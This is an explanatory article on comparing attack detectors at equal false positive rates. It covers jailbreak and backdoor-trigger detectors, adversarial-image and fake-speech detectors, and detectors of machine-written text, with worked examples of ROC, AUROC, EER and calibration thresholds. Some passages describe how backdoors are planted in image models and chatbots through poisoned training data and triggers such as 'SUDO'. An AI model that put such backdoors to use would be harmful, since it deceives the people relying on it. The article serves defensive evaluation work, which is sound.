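# Comparing Detectors at Equal False Positive Rates: Fairness and Realism

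## Detector scores, thresholds and error rates

An attack detector is a program that estimates whether someone made an input to deceive or misuse a computer system. Some detectors look for jailbreak prompts, which are worded to make a chatbot produce something its developer trained it to refuse. Others look for backdoor triggers, which are words or patterns that set off behaviour an attacker hid in a model during training. There are also detectors for adversarial images, which carry small changes that cause an image classifier to err, and for spoofed faces and voices, which imitate a real person's to pass an identity check. Detectors of machine-written text that someone passes off as their own are also attack detectors.

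All of these detectors miss some attacks and flag some harmless inputs. An operator can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, so knowing that a detector catches 90% of attacks means little without its false positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless inputs it flags. Researchers who want to rank detectors therefore often adjust each one to the same FPR and compare how many attacks each catches, which is called a matched-FPR comparison. How well the results apply to a detector in daily use depends on how the researchers made the adjustment and which data they used to make it.

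### Scores, thresholds and operating points

Most detectors give each input a numerical score, and a higher score means the input is more likely to be an attack. Some jailbreak detectors measure how improbable a prompt's wording is, while others compare the chatbot's internal activity with the activity that known attacks cause. The operator then picks a threshold, and the detector flags every input that scores above it.

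The table gives invented scores for ten chatbot inputs, five of them attacks and five harmless, and the resulting decisions at two thresholds.

| Input | Score | Threshold 0.85 | Threshold 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.95 | flagged | flagged |
| Attack | 0.90 | flagged | flagged |
| Harmless (a novelist's question about poisons) | 0.80 | passed | flagged |
| Attack | 0.70 | passed | flagged |
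| Attack | 0.60 | passed | flagged |
| Harmless | 0.50 | passed | passed |
| Harmless | 0.40 | passed | passed |
| Attack (in unusually polite wording) | 0.30 | passed | passed |
| Harmless | 0.20 | passed | passed |
| Harmless | 0.10 | passed | passed |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags. The detection rate, which many papers call the true positive rate or TPR, is the share of attacks that it flags. With the threshold at 0.85, the detector flags none of the five harmless inputs and two of the five attacks, so the FPR is 0% and the detection rate is 40%. Lowering the threshold to 0.55 raises the FPR to 20% and the detection rate to 80%. Each pair of rates is an operating point. A paper could truthfully report either 40% or 80% as the detection rate of the same detector.

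Lowering a threshold can only add flags, so neither the true positive rate nor the false positive rate can fall. The right balance depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example of unlocking a phone, where a good setting might let a random stranger in once in 10,000 attempts and lock the owner out once in 100,000.

Papers differ in which class they give higher scores. Speech researchers often give genuine recordings the higher score, so the detector rejects whatever falls below the threshold. In out-of-distribution detection, the task of spotting inputs unlike a model's training data, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) found in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* that authors disagree on which class to call positive. As a result, "FPR@95" can refer to different quantities in two benchmarks.

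### The ROC curve and two summaries of it

Each threshold gives one operating point. Plotting these points for every possible threshold, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical, gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. *ROC Analysis* (Flach, 2016) describes a way to draw the curve by hand. You sort the inputs from highest score to lowest, start at the bottom left corner, and go down the list, stepping up for each attack and right for each harmless input.

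With five inputs of each class, every step covers 20 percentage points. For the ten inputs in the table, the curve goes two steps up, one right, two up, two right, one up and two right. It passes through the points for the 0.85 threshold (FPR 0%, detection 40%) and the 0.55 threshold (FPR 20%, detection 80%), and ends at the top right corner, where the detector flags everything.

Researchers use the area under this curve, the AUROC, to summarize a detector in one number. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn attack scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless input. The table gives 25 pairs of one attack and one harmless input. The attacks at 0.95 and 0.90 outscore all five harmless inputs, those at 0.70 and 0.60 outscore four each, and the one at 0.30 outscores two. The attack therefore scores higher in 20 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.8. A detector that ranks every attack above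 every harmless input has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give about 0.5. Flach notes that a detector also gets 0.5 if it ranks half of the attacks above every harmless input and the other half below, although it is excellent against the first half and useless against the second.

The AUROC is also the average of the detection rates obtained by setting the threshold at each harmless input's score in turn. Here the five rates are 40%, 80%, 80%, 100% and 100%, which average 80%. Three of them come from thresholds at which the detector flags at least 40% of harmless inputs. Few operators would run a detector that way, so it is a weakness that these thresholds count as much towards the AUROC as the ones operators might use.

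A detector with a high AUROC can therefore detect very few attacks at a low FPR. Suppose that every attack outscores exactly 94% of harmless inputs. The AUROC is then 0.94, and the detector catches every attack at an FPR of 7% and none at an FPR of 5%. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) report a similar result from testing a jailbreak detector called MTK on the chatbot Llama-2. For one group of attacks, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 but detected only 11.4% of the attacks at a threshold set for 5% false positives.

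The other common summary is the equal error rate (EER), usually the main figure reported in research on fake speech. It is the error rate at the threshold where the share of harmless inputs the detector flags equals the share of attacks it misses. In the table, that threshold is 0.55, where the detector flags one harmless input in five and misses one attack in five, so the EER is 20%. A lower EER is better. In a finite data set the two rates may never be exactly equal, so *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* (2025) follows a common convention and reports their average at the threshold where they are closest.

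Both the AUROC and the EER depend only on how a detector ranks the inputs. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, prove that any transformation that preserves the order of the scores leaves the ROC curve, and therefore the EER, unchanged. Doubling every score in the table, for example, leaves the AUROC at 0.8 and the EER at 20%. But if an operator had already fixed the threshold at 0.55, the detector would now flag all five attacks and three of the five harmless inputs, an FPR of 60%.

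### Why low false positive rates matter

An FPR of 20% is too high for most uses. Even an FPR of 1% can produce far more false alarms than true ones, because harmless inputs usually outnumber attacks by a wide margin. If a service receives one million harmless requests and 100 attacks a day, a detector with an FPR of 1% and a detection rate of 80% will raise 10,000 false alarms and 80 true ones each day, so about 0.8% of its alarms will be real.

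The general rule follows from Bayes' theorem, and *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) puts it in terms of odds:

odds that an alarm is real = (detection rate ÷ FPR) × (attacks ÷ harmless inputs)

For the service in the example, this gives 80 × 1/10,000, or one real alarm for every 125 false ones. A better detection rate would hardly help, because even if the detector caught all 100 attacks, just under 1% of its alarms would be real. At the original detection rate, cutting the FPR to 0.1% would raise that share to about 7%. For half of all alarms to be real, the FPR would have to fall to 0.008%, or one harmless request in 12,500.

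Security researchers have known since at least 2000 that when intrusions are rare, even a low FPR can produce mostly false alarms. That year, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson considered a small computer installation with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even with perfect detection, the FPR had to be around 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of the alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, the installation's one security officer would face about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. Axelsson expected the officer to start ignoring the alarms long before false ones became that common. He based this on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, and acknowledged that nobody had run the relevant experiments in computer security.

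A chatbot that blocks flagged requests automatically has no officer to wear out. It does refuse 10,000 legitimate requests a day.

These results depend on how rare attacks are, and the 100 attacks a day in the example are an assumption. With 100,000 attacks a day, 89% of the same detector's alarms would be real. The FPR and the detection rate do not depend on how rare attacks are, because each is a share within one class of input, so researchers can measure them on a test set with far more attacks than real traffic contains. Whether an FPR counts as low still depends on the traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues report results at 5%, for comparison with earlier work, and at 1%, which they treat as the stricter setting closer to deployment. In the example, an FPR of 1% produced 10,000 false alarms a day.

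### Three data sets

The rates that a paper reports depend on three collections of data, and confusion between them causes much of the trouble with matched comparisons.

A detector's scores depend on its training or reference data. Some detectors are trained on labelled examples, while others compare each new input with a stored bank of examples. MTK compares inputs with a bank of 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts. Replacing those prompts changes the scores of new inputs, even if the rest of the program stays the same.

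A calibration set fixes the threshold. It consists of harmless inputs, and the method is simple: choose the FPR that the service can bear, score the calibration set, and put the threshold at the score that only that share of the inputs exceeds. With 1,000 harmless prompts and a target of 5%, the threshold goes just below the 50th highest score. In the notation of Tehabsim and colleagues, where s(x; R) is the score of input x given reference data R, C is the calibration set and α is the target FPR,

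threshold = the (1 − α) quantile of the scores s(x; R) over all x in C.

This formula does not use attacks, so a company can set such a threshold before its service has been attacked, as long as it has harmless inputs resembling those its users will send.

The test set needs attacks, to measure the detection rate, and harmless inputs that were not in the calibration set, to measure the FPR. The FPR on the calibration set is uninformative because the threshold was chosen to make it match the target. The FPR on new harmless inputs, called the realised FPR, can differ from the target. Tehabsim and colleagues kept the two sets of harmless inputs separate. In one set-up, they calibrated on about 1,000 real user prompts and measured the realised FPR on 500 others from the same source.

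A threshold chosen with the labelled test data is an oracle threshold, and no deployed detector has one. In the ten-input example, finding the EER threshold of 0.55 required knowing which inputs were attacks. An oracle threshold can also differ from one attack to the next, but the operator of a real service has to choose a single value.

Zhou and Wang tested a fake-speech detector on recordings from the collection it was trained for and on a collection from elsewhere. Its EER was 0.21% on the original collection and 11.2% on the other, which suggests that the detector was weaker on the new recordings but still usable. However, when they kept the threshold from the original collection, as a deployed system would have to, the detector rejected 78.7% of the genuine speech in the new collection and let through only 0.3% of the fakes. The threshold was far too strict for the new recordings, and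 the EER did not reveal this.

The EER can still be a reasonable choice despite that result. *Exploring Active Data Selection Strategies for Continuous Training in Deepfake Detection* (2025) acknowledges that the EER requires an oracle threshold, but reports it because it measures how well a detector separates fake from real images, independent of how well the threshold was chosen. *AUDDT* (2025), a toolkit for testing detectors of fake audio, mainly reports accuracy at one threshold instead, on the grounds that a system in production needs a threshold fixed in advance for every kind of input it will receive.

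Any comparison at equal false positive rates has to address both fairness and realism. It is fair if the detector with the higher detection rate has better scores, not just a more lenient threshold. It is realistic if it predicts how each detector would perform in service, where the operator has to choose a threshold before the attack arrives.

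## The case for comparing detectors at the same false positive rate

A detector can catch more attacks by lowering its threshold, up to the point where it flags everything and is useless. So if one paper reports that detector A catches 90% of attacks and another reports that detector B catches 80%, A may have better scores, or it may just use a threshold that flags more inputs.

Detectors' default thresholds differ in strictness. Developers put their scores on different scales, so a default threshold of 0.5 can flag no harmless inputs with one detector and nearly all of them with another. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing about a detector from a detection rate reported without its false positive rate (FPR). Matching the FPRs removes the difference in strictness, so any remaining difference in detection comes from the scores or from chance.

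*Gate AI* (2026), a company's report on its own detector of attacks on language models, compares that detector with competitors' published results at equal false positive rates (FPRs). The competitors had published their figures at very different operating points. For each figure that came with an FPR, the company re-evaluated its own detector at the threshold that gave the same FPR on the same data set. One competitor, Lakera, had published no FPR for three sets of attacks, so the company assumed 1% and marked those rows because the actual rate may have been different.

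### The Neyman-Pearson formulation

Statisticians have studied this problem since 1933, when Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson asked which test of a hypothesis misses least for a given rate of false alarms. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, apply the idea to classifiers. For attack detection it reads:

maximise the detection rate, subject to FPR ≤ α

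The operator first chooses α, the highest false positive rate they will accept (such as 5%), and then maximizes the detection rate within that limit.

Once a detector's scores are fixed, only the threshold is left to choose. Raising it cannot increase the detection rate, so the best permitted threshold is the lowest one that keeps the FPR at or below α. A calibration set of harmless inputs gives this threshold, which is the same for every later attack.

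In the previous section's ten-input table, the five harmless inputs scored 0.80, 0.50, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10. If α is 20%, the detector may flag one of them, so the threshold is 0.50. The threshold would stay at 0.50 whatever the attacks scored. The detector would catch all five attacks if they each scored 0.95 and none if they each scored 0.30.

A threshold that minimises the total number of mistakes, by contrast, depends on how the attacks score. For the original table, any value from 0.50 up to just under 0.60 is best, with one false alarm and one missed attack. If all five attacks scored 0.95, the best value would be at least 0.80, with no mistakes. The operator therefore has to know the attack scores and, outside a test set, how common attacks are. Tong and colleagues draw a similar contrast with cost-sensitive learning, which weights the two kinds of error differently but doesn't guarantee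 a limit on either.

Designing the best possible detector still requires knowing the attacks, because that detector ranks each input by how much more common it is among attacks than among harmless inputs. Tong and colleagues propose training the scoring function on examples of both classes, then setting the threshold on harmless examples kept out of the training. They also add a safety margin, because a threshold with a false positive rate of exactly α on a finite sample will have a higher rate on new data about half the time.

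### Default thresholds in the RAID benchmark

Default thresholds can differ widely among detectors of machine-written text. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested twelve of these detectors, four of them commercial, on more than six million texts from eleven language models, including GPT-4. Many developers were then claiming accuracies of 99% or higher. *RAID* fixed the false positive rate at 5%, on the grounds that labelling a person's writing as machine-made does serious harm, and was one of the first shared benchmarks in the field to fix and disclose that rate.

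They found each threshold by a search that used only human-written texts. The search started at 0.5 and moved in steps towards the target. Whenever it overshot, it halved the step and reversed direction. It stopped when the FPR was within 0.05 percentage points of 5%, or after 50 rounds. They ran it separately for each of eight kinds of text, such as news, poems and recipes, so each detector had eight thresholds. For the detector RADAR, these ranged from 0.016 for recipes to 0.997 for film reviews. The Neyman-Pearson formulation allows thresholds to be set without machine-written text, but they measured the benchmark's reported FPR on the same human-written texts they had used to set the thresholds.

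The table gives some of their results. The middle column shows the share of human texts that each detector flags at a threshold of 0.5. The last column shows the share of machine-written texts it catches at a false positive rate of 5%, when the texts have not been deliberately disguised.

| Detector | FPR at threshold 0.5 | Detection rate at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| GLTR | 99.3% | 62.6% |
| LLMDet | 96.0% | 35.0% |
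| Fast-DetectGPT | 23.2% | 73.6% |
| RoBERTa, trained on ChatGPT answers | 15.8% | 44.8% |
| RADAR | 3.48% | 70.9% |
| Winston | 0.55% | 71.0% |
| Originality | 0.25% | 85.0% |
| Binoculars | 0.00% | 79.6% |

Comparing detectors at a threshold of 0.5 would greatly favor LLMDet, which flags nearly everything at that threshold. At a false positive rate (FPR) of 5%, it has the lowest detection rate of all twelve detectors. Winston's developers claimed an accuracy of 99.98%, the highest of any detector tested, but at the same FPR it detected 71.0% of the machine-written texts. Dugan and colleagues found that detectors could reach the accuracies quoted in popular reports, but only at high FPRs.

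They also describe the trained neural detectors as having FPRs "frequently over 10% and never under 1%" at common thresholds, but their own figures are lower. Of the four such detectors they tested at thresholds from 0.25 to 0.95, only the RoBERTa model trained on ChatGPT answers ever exceeded 10%, and another RoBERTa model fell to 0.25% at the strictest threshold. The case for matching FPRs doesn't depend on the stronger claim, because a spread from 0% to 99.3% at one nominal threshold already makes unadjusted detection rates incomparable.

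### A matched comparison in NormDetect

An FPR of 5% would be too high for a website that screens every post. Cui, Meng and Tang (2026) aimed for 0.1% in *NormDetect*. Their detector builds on Binoculars, which judges a text by how predictable it is to two related language models. Replacing Latin letters with Cyrillic or Greek ones that look the same easily fools Binoculars. In their tests, this reduced the share of machine-written texts it caught from 75.5% to 4.2%.

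NormDetect changes the letters back and removes invisible characters, then computes the Binoculars score of the cleaned text. It combines this score with the output of a small classifier, using a separate classifier for each section of the site. To set the classifier's weight, Cui and colleagues tried several values on training data. They discarded any that flagged more than 0.5% of the human texts in any of five held-out portions and, of the rest, kept the one that caught the most machine-written text.

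They then set a single threshold for each detector on 3,000 human texts and measured detection on 600 machine-written ones. They used a further 7,521 human texts, the guard set, to check the realised FPR. A detector passed this check only if the 95% upper confidence limit on its FPR was at most 1% overall and in every section.

Cui and colleagues used the same method to set every threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1%, but still ended up comparing NormDetect and Fast-DetectGPT at different rates. Fast-DetectGPT caught 60.3% of the machine-written texts and NormDetect caught 55.5%. Fast-DetectGPT also flagged 21 texts in the guard set, 2.8 times as many as expected at 0.1%, while NormDetect flagged 8.

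In an appendix, they lowered NormDetect's threshold until it flagged 21 of the guard texts, as many as Fast-DetectGPT did. NormDetect's detection rate rose to 61.2%, compared with 60.3% for Fast-DetectGPT. The difference is five texts out of 600, and its confidence interval includes zero. So Fast-DetectGPT's original lead came from its higher false positive rate, and at the same rate the two detectors perform about equally well.

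### Diagnosis and forecast

Cui and colleagues say that the adjusted threshold is "not an operating point of either detector", because they derived it from the evaluation data. A website could not set a threshold this way, since the guard texts represent posts it has not yet received.

No operator could have chosen that threshold, so the figure of 61.2% is a poor forecast. It is still useful for the appendix's purpose, which was to find out why one detector had caught more than the other. Comparing detectors at equal false positive rates (FPRs) also supports one of the paper's main claims. NormDetect had caught 5.0 points more than Binoculars with cleaned text, but had flagged one more human text in the guard set. At equal numbers of false alarms, its lead was 4.0 points, and the interval excluded zero. When Cui and colleagues rebuilt the detectors on two other families of language models,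 Ministral and Qwen, the lead vanished at equal FPRs.

A website choosing a detector needs to estimate how it will perform on new posts. If the site followed the paper's procedure with a target FPR of 0.1%, the best estimate from these data is that NormDetect would catch 55.5% of the machine-written posts and flag about one human post in 940. Fast-DetectGPT would catch 60.3% and flag about one in 360. The site could accept more false alarms and give NormDetect a higher target. But it would still have to set the threshold on the texts it has, and the FPR on new texts can be far from the target, as Fast-DetectGPT's 21 flags show.

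The same caution applies to the comparisons in *Gate AI*, where the company chose each matched threshold using the same data it used to score its detector. *Gate AI* calls this "double-dipping" and acknowledges that the results are slightly better than a threshold fixed in advance would have produced.

### The chosen rate can change the ranking

Comparing detectors at the same FPR removes the arbitrary thresholds, but someone still has to choose that FPR, and the choice can decide which detector ranks first. In RAID, Originality led at an FPR of 5%, with a detection rate of 85.0% to Binoculars' 79.6%, but Binoculars was clearly the best of the twelve detectors at low FPRs. Originality could not get below an FPR of 0.62%, so a service that can tolerate only 0.1% could not use it.

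The size of a lead can also depend on the rate. Cui and colleagues moved the threshold across the guard set to cover FPRs from 0.05% to 1%. NormDetect's lead was largest at the strict end, where it caught 11.0 points more than Fast-DetectGPT. At 0.28%, the rate in the appendix, the lead was under one point. Both figures are valid measures of NormDetect's lead at equal FPRs.

Rankings change in this way because a very low FPR makes the result depend on a few unusual harmless inputs. With 3,000 human texts and a target of 0.1%, roughly the three highest-scoring texts determine the threshold. A detector may separate typical human and machine texts very well, but if it gives a handful of human texts extreme scores, the threshold has to be set above them, and much of the machine text goes undetected. Cui and colleagues had this problem with the small classifiers in NormDetect. At 0.1%, the classifiers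 alone caught 48.0% of machine-written texts, while Binoculars caught 50.5% on cleaned text without any of the classifiers' training. Combining the classifiers with Binoculars caught 55.5%.

A researcher who sees every detector's full curve before choosing the FPR can pick a rate that favours a preferred detector. Fixing the rate beforehand, based on how many false alarms the intended users could tolerate, prevents this.

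### Equal rates can have unequal costs

Two detectors with the same FPR may flag different people. In the guard set, the detector DivEye flagged 12 human texts, eight recipes and four Reddit posts. BiScope flagged 13, spread over five of the eight sections, with no more than four in any one. The totals are nearly the same, but with DivEye most of the harm would fall on people who write recipes.

The section-by-section check in NormDetect is meant to catch such cases, and it has a large effect on the paper's conclusions. DeBERTa-v3, a language model that Cui and colleagues trained to recognise machine-written text, flagged seven guard texts, as many as Binoculars did on cleaned text. It caught 82.8% of the machine-written texts, compared with 50.5% for Binoculars. If only overall FPR counted, DeBERTa-v3 would win easily. Cui and colleagues leave it out of their ranking because its upper confidence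 limit for reviews was 1.20%, above the permitted 1%. It flagged two of 521 reviews, while Binoculars flagged one and passed. Protecting every group of writers is a sound principle, but a difference of one review is weak evidence for preferring a detector that misses almost three times as many machine-written texts.

The harm of a single false alarm also depends on what happens next. A website can send a flagged post to a human reviewer, whereas a student accused of cheating may be punished. Dugan and colleagues oppose any use of these detectors for discipline. Two detectors with equal FPRs make such mistakes at the same rate, but that doesn't establish whether the rate is acceptable.

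Detectors can also differ in speed. *Constructive Noise Defeats Adversarial Noise* (Shen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) introduces Falcon, a detector of adversarial images. Falcon adds noise tailored to the image and checks whether the image classifier's output changes, which happens more readily with an adversarial image than with an ordinary one. The paper also tests RS, a detector that uses plain random noise and needs about 1,000 queries to the classifier for each image, while Falcon needs two. When the classifier was a commercial service run by Baidu, Falcon took 1.6 seconds per image and RS took 700, which is too slow for most services whatever its detection rate.

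### Detectors that only answer yes or no

RS and MIAED are also hard to compare at a matched FPR because they have no threshold to adjust. RS flags an image if the classifier's prediction changes, and MIAED flags one if a second classifier gives it a different label from the first. Shen and colleagues compared the other detectors at an FPR of 5% but had to report these two at whatever rates they produced. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, the rates were 7.80% for MIAED and 12.24% for RS.

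Detectors can sometimes be compared even when their false positive rates differ. Against an attack called VNIFGSM on the same images, Falcon caught 90.50% at a false positive rate of 5%, while RS caught 77.25% at 12.24%. Falcon was better because it caught more attacks with fewer false alarms. But MagNet, another rival, caught 57.32% at 5%. It caught fewer attacks than RS but also raised fewer false alarms, so these figures alone aren't enough to tell which of the two is better.

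In theory, RS can reach 5% by acting on only some of its alarms, chosen at random. The share p has to satisfy p × 12.24% = 5%, so p is about 0.41. Ignoring the other alarms lowers the detection rate in the same proportion:

detection rate = 0.41 × 77.25% ≈ 32%

At an FPR of 5%, then, MagNet's 57.32% beats RS. The method works for any two operating points: an operator can reach every point on the straight line between them on the ROC curve by choosing between them at random. This gives researchers a fair way to compare a yes-or-no detector with others, but it would be a strange defence, because RS would let through 59% of the adversarial images it had detected, and a blocked attacker could resend the same image, which might then get through.

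The straight line between two measured points describes only a detector that randomises between them. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) recalculated published results for guardrails that judge text by its similarity to known examples. The public code had used such lines to estimate error rates, although the guardrails made fixed decisions. For one simple classifier, this method gave an FPR of 50%, while counting the actual decisions gave 1.5% (23 false alarms in 1,500 harmless cases). Direct counting changed the FPR in 19 of the 21 configurations.

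Adjusting the detector that does have a threshold is often more sensible. *BioFirewall* (2026) compares a biosecurity screening gate with several language models, each of which has a single operating point. For each comparison, it sets the gate's threshold to allow as many false alarms as the model made. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, flagged one of 100 hazardous records and one of 100 harmless ones, while the gate flagged 63 hazardous records with one false alarm. This method needs no randomising, but it compares the detectors only at the yes-or-no system's FPR, which may not be one that any user wants. Equal numbers of false alarms may also give different rates if the detectors deal with different numbers of harmless records. DeepSeek-v4-flash raised 12 false alarms on the 66 harmless records it dealt with, an FPR of 18.2%, while the gate's 12 came from all 100 harmless records, an FPR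 of 12.0%.

A researcher can also replace the yes-or-no rule with a score. Luminol-AIDetect, a detector of machine-written text, takes a majority vote over five measurements. The vote flagged 14.2% of the human texts that Cui and colleagues used to set thresholds, so it could not run at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Cui and colleagues instead averaged the strength of the five measurements to get a score they could threshold. The modified detector caught 12.2% of machine-written texts, but this result is weak evidence of how well the original performs.

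Even a detector that outputs a numerical score may be impossible to adjust to a chosen false positive rate. ZeroGPT, one of the commercial detectors in RAID, flagged 52% of human-written recipes at its maximum threshold of 1.0. Dugan and colleagues marked its results with an asterisk to show that it had not reached a 5% false positive rate.

### AUROC as an alternative

Some researchers avoid choosing an FPR by reporting the AUROC, which needs no threshold. Nobody can then improve a detector's result by picking a favourable rate. The AUROC is useful when a detector may be used in many services whose tolerance for false alarms is unknown.

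The drawback of the AUROC is that it hardly reflects how well a detector works at the FPRs people would use. It averages the detection rate over all FPRs from 0 to 100%, so the part of the curve below an FPR of 1% adds at most 0.01. Suppose two detectors have the same curve above 1%, but below it one catches every attack and the other catches none. Their AUROCs differ by only 0.01, even though only the first would be useful to a service that needs an FPR under 1%.

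Tehabsim and colleagues raise this objection to earlier research on jailbreak detectors, which mostly reported threshold-free summaries. They cite Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who argued for reporting the detection rate at low FPRs instead. Other researchers use a partial AUROC, which averages the detection rate only over a range of acceptable FPRs, such as 0 to 1%. That removes the irrelevant part of the curve, but when two detectors have equal averages, one can still have a higher detection rate at some FPRs in the range and a lower one at others.

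Showing the whole curve over the acceptable range avoids this problem, because readers can see whether the detectors' ranking changes. Cui and colleagues did so for FPRs from 0.05% to 1%, and NormDetect was ahead of the other plotted detectors throughout, although near 0.28% its lead over Fast-DetectGPT was those five texts out of 600.

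## When equal false positive rates require a different threshold for each attack

Dugan et al. and Cui et al. set their thresholds on human-written texts alone. A student who hands in a chatbot's essay doesn't change those texts, so their scores and the threshold stay the same. Backdoor attacks can be different because the attacker tampers with a model, and many backdoor detectors use that same model to compute their scores. The same harmless photograph may then get a different score under each attack. To hold the FPR at 5%, a researcher has to set a new threshold for each attack.

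Whether an operator could do the same depends on which data the threshold comes from.

### Three sources for a threshold

If attacks don't affect the harmless data used to set a detector's threshold, the same threshold can be used for every attack. This is usually the case for detectors of jailbreak prompts, adversarial images, fake speech and machine-written text, because the attacker controls only the inputs they submit.

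A threshold can also come from harmless data whose scores the attack has changed. The inputs are still harmless and may be the very same files, but attack a has produced a tampered model M_a, and the detector uses M_a to score them:

threshold for attack a = the (1 − α) quantile of s(x; M_a) over all x in C

If two attacks shift the upper end of the harmless scores by different amounts, no single threshold gives the target FPR, α, for both. To compute the threshold for each attack, the operator needs the tampered model but no examples of the attack.

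The remaining option is to set the threshold using the attack's own data, which gives an oracle threshold. A researcher might try every threshold on the labelled test set and keep the one with the highest F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real.

When a paper uses a different threshold for each attack, an operator may or may not be able to do the same.

### How a backdoor changes the scores of clean images

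An attacker usually plants a backdoor by adding altered examples, called poison, to the training data. They might add a small white square, called the trigger, to pictures of many different things and label them all "airplane". A model trained on this data classifies ordinary pictures correctly but labels any picture with the square "airplane".

In *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained models with seven such attacks, poisoning 10% of the training images each time. The earliest of the seven, BadNets, uses a fixed patch. One model poisoned this way still classified 91.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and gave the attacker's chosen label to 95.0% of the images with the trigger. Other attacks are harder to spot by eye. Blended mixes a second picture into the image, and WaNet warps the image slightly.

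The detector TeCo checks each image that a user submits to a suspect model. It applies 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, noise and fog, and raises the severity of each from 1 to 5 until the model's prediction changes. It records that severity, or 6 if the prediction never changes. The score is the standard deviation of the 15 recorded numbers.

Most kinds of damage change the answer for a clean image at about the same severity. If all 15 numbers are 3 or 4, the score is at most 0.5. With a triggered image, some kinds of damage destroy the trigger at the lowest severity while others leave it working, so the numbers vary more. If about half are 1 and the rest are 6, the score is about 2.5.

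TeCo gets all of these predictions from the suspect model. Models trained on differently poisoned data have different weights, so light blur may change one model's prediction for a clean photograph while much heavier blur leaves another model's prediction unchanged. The table gives invented scores for the same five clean images under two backdoored models, and for five images carrying each model's trigger.

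| Input | Score under model A | Score under model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Clean | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Clean | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Clean | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Triggered | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Triggered | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Triggered | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Triggered | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Triggered | 1.2 | 1.5 |

An FPR of 20% requires a threshold of 0.5 under model A and 1.0 under model B, which gives detection rates of 100% and 80%. If the operator keeps A's threshold for model B, the detector flags four of the five clean images, an FPR of 80%. If the operator keeps B's threshold for model A, the FPR is 0% but the detector misses three of the five attacks.

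The shifts can also be large in practice. Liu and colleagues chose the best threshold for their BadNets model on CIFAR-10, then applied the same threshold to models from the six other attacks, all with the same architecture.

| Attack | FPR | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Blended | 10.2% | 99.7% |
| Low-frequency | 11.6% | 98.9% |
| LIRA | 11.8% | 98.8% |
| SSBA | 16.4% | 86.0% |
| WaNet | 19.9% | 91.7% |
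| Input-aware | 21.0% | 94.7% |

Liu and colleagues present these results as evidence that TeCo works against attacks it was not tuned for, and the detection rates support this claim. But the FPR is twice as high under Input-aware as under Blended. To compare the attacks at an FPR of 10%, the researcher would have to raise the threshold for the Input-aware model, which could lower its 94.7% detection rate but not increase it.

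A model without a backdoor can differ even more. On a set of traffic-sign images, thresholds from backdoored models flagged about 55% of clean images when applied to a clean model. Liu and colleagues suggest that an owner could test a suspect model by running clean images through it and judging from the share of alarms whether it has a backdoor. An operator who replaced a backdoored model with a clean one without changing the threshold would reject more than half of all legitimate images.

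### Backdoor detectors whose harmless scores hardly move

Some backdoor detectors don't use the suspect model. FreqDetector, an alternative to TeCo, is a separate classifier that looks for traces of a trigger in an image's frequencies. In its original form, it flagged 3.1% of clean CIFAR-10 images under all seven attacks. Its detection rate ranged from 3.7% for WaNet to 99.9% for Input-aware. The attacks didn't affect its scores on clean images, so these detection rates can be compared at a single threshold.

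ONION, a detector for text, is similar. It removes words from a prompt one at a time and uses GPT-2, a small language model, to measure how much more natural the rest becomes. Yi, Huang and colleagues tested it in *Probe Before You Talk* (2025) on prompts meant for three backdoored chatbots. Its results were identical for all three, as expected, since it ignores the chatbot. At an FPR of 5%, it caught 4% of one set of harmful prompts when the trigger was the single word "SUDO" and 71% when the trigger was a long quotation.

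Even when a detector uses the suspect model, its scores on harmless images may stay stable across attacks. Scaled prediction consistency (SPC) multiplies an image's pixel values by each whole number from 2 to 12. The score is the share of these brightened copies for which the model's prediction stays the same. A trigger tends to keep working in the copies, so a high score suggests poison. In *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled*, Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024) ran SPC with a threshold of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 training sets poisoned by seven attacks. The FPR stayed between 17.8% and 18.9%, while the detection rate ranged from 4.2% to 93.7%.

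Setting a separate threshold for each attack would have changed the SPC comparison very little but the TeCo comparison a lot. To decide whether an attack needs its own threshold, researchers therefore have to measure how far it moves the scores of harmless inputs, not just check whether it tampered with the model.

### TeCo with three kinds of threshold

The main results for TeCo are AUROCs and best F1 scores, neither of which requires a threshold that an operator could set. In a supplement, Liu and colleagues also tried three ways of choosing a threshold. For each, they report accuracy, the share of all test images that TeCo classified correctly, about half of which were triggered. The figures below are averages over their attacks and five image collections, for convolutional networks and for vision transformers, a newer kind of image model.

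| Threshold | Data needed | Convolutional networks | Vision transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score of 50 clean images | Clean images | 90.5% | 88.9% |
| Average of the best thresholds for the individual attacks | Labelled attacks | 86.3% | 82.3% |
| Fixed at 1 | None | 79.2% | 78.7% |

Liu and colleagues call the averaged threshold "static" and describe it as suitable for defenders who can set only one threshold for all possible attacks. But they computed it from the best F1 thresholds for the same attacks they then tested, so it is still an oracle threshold.

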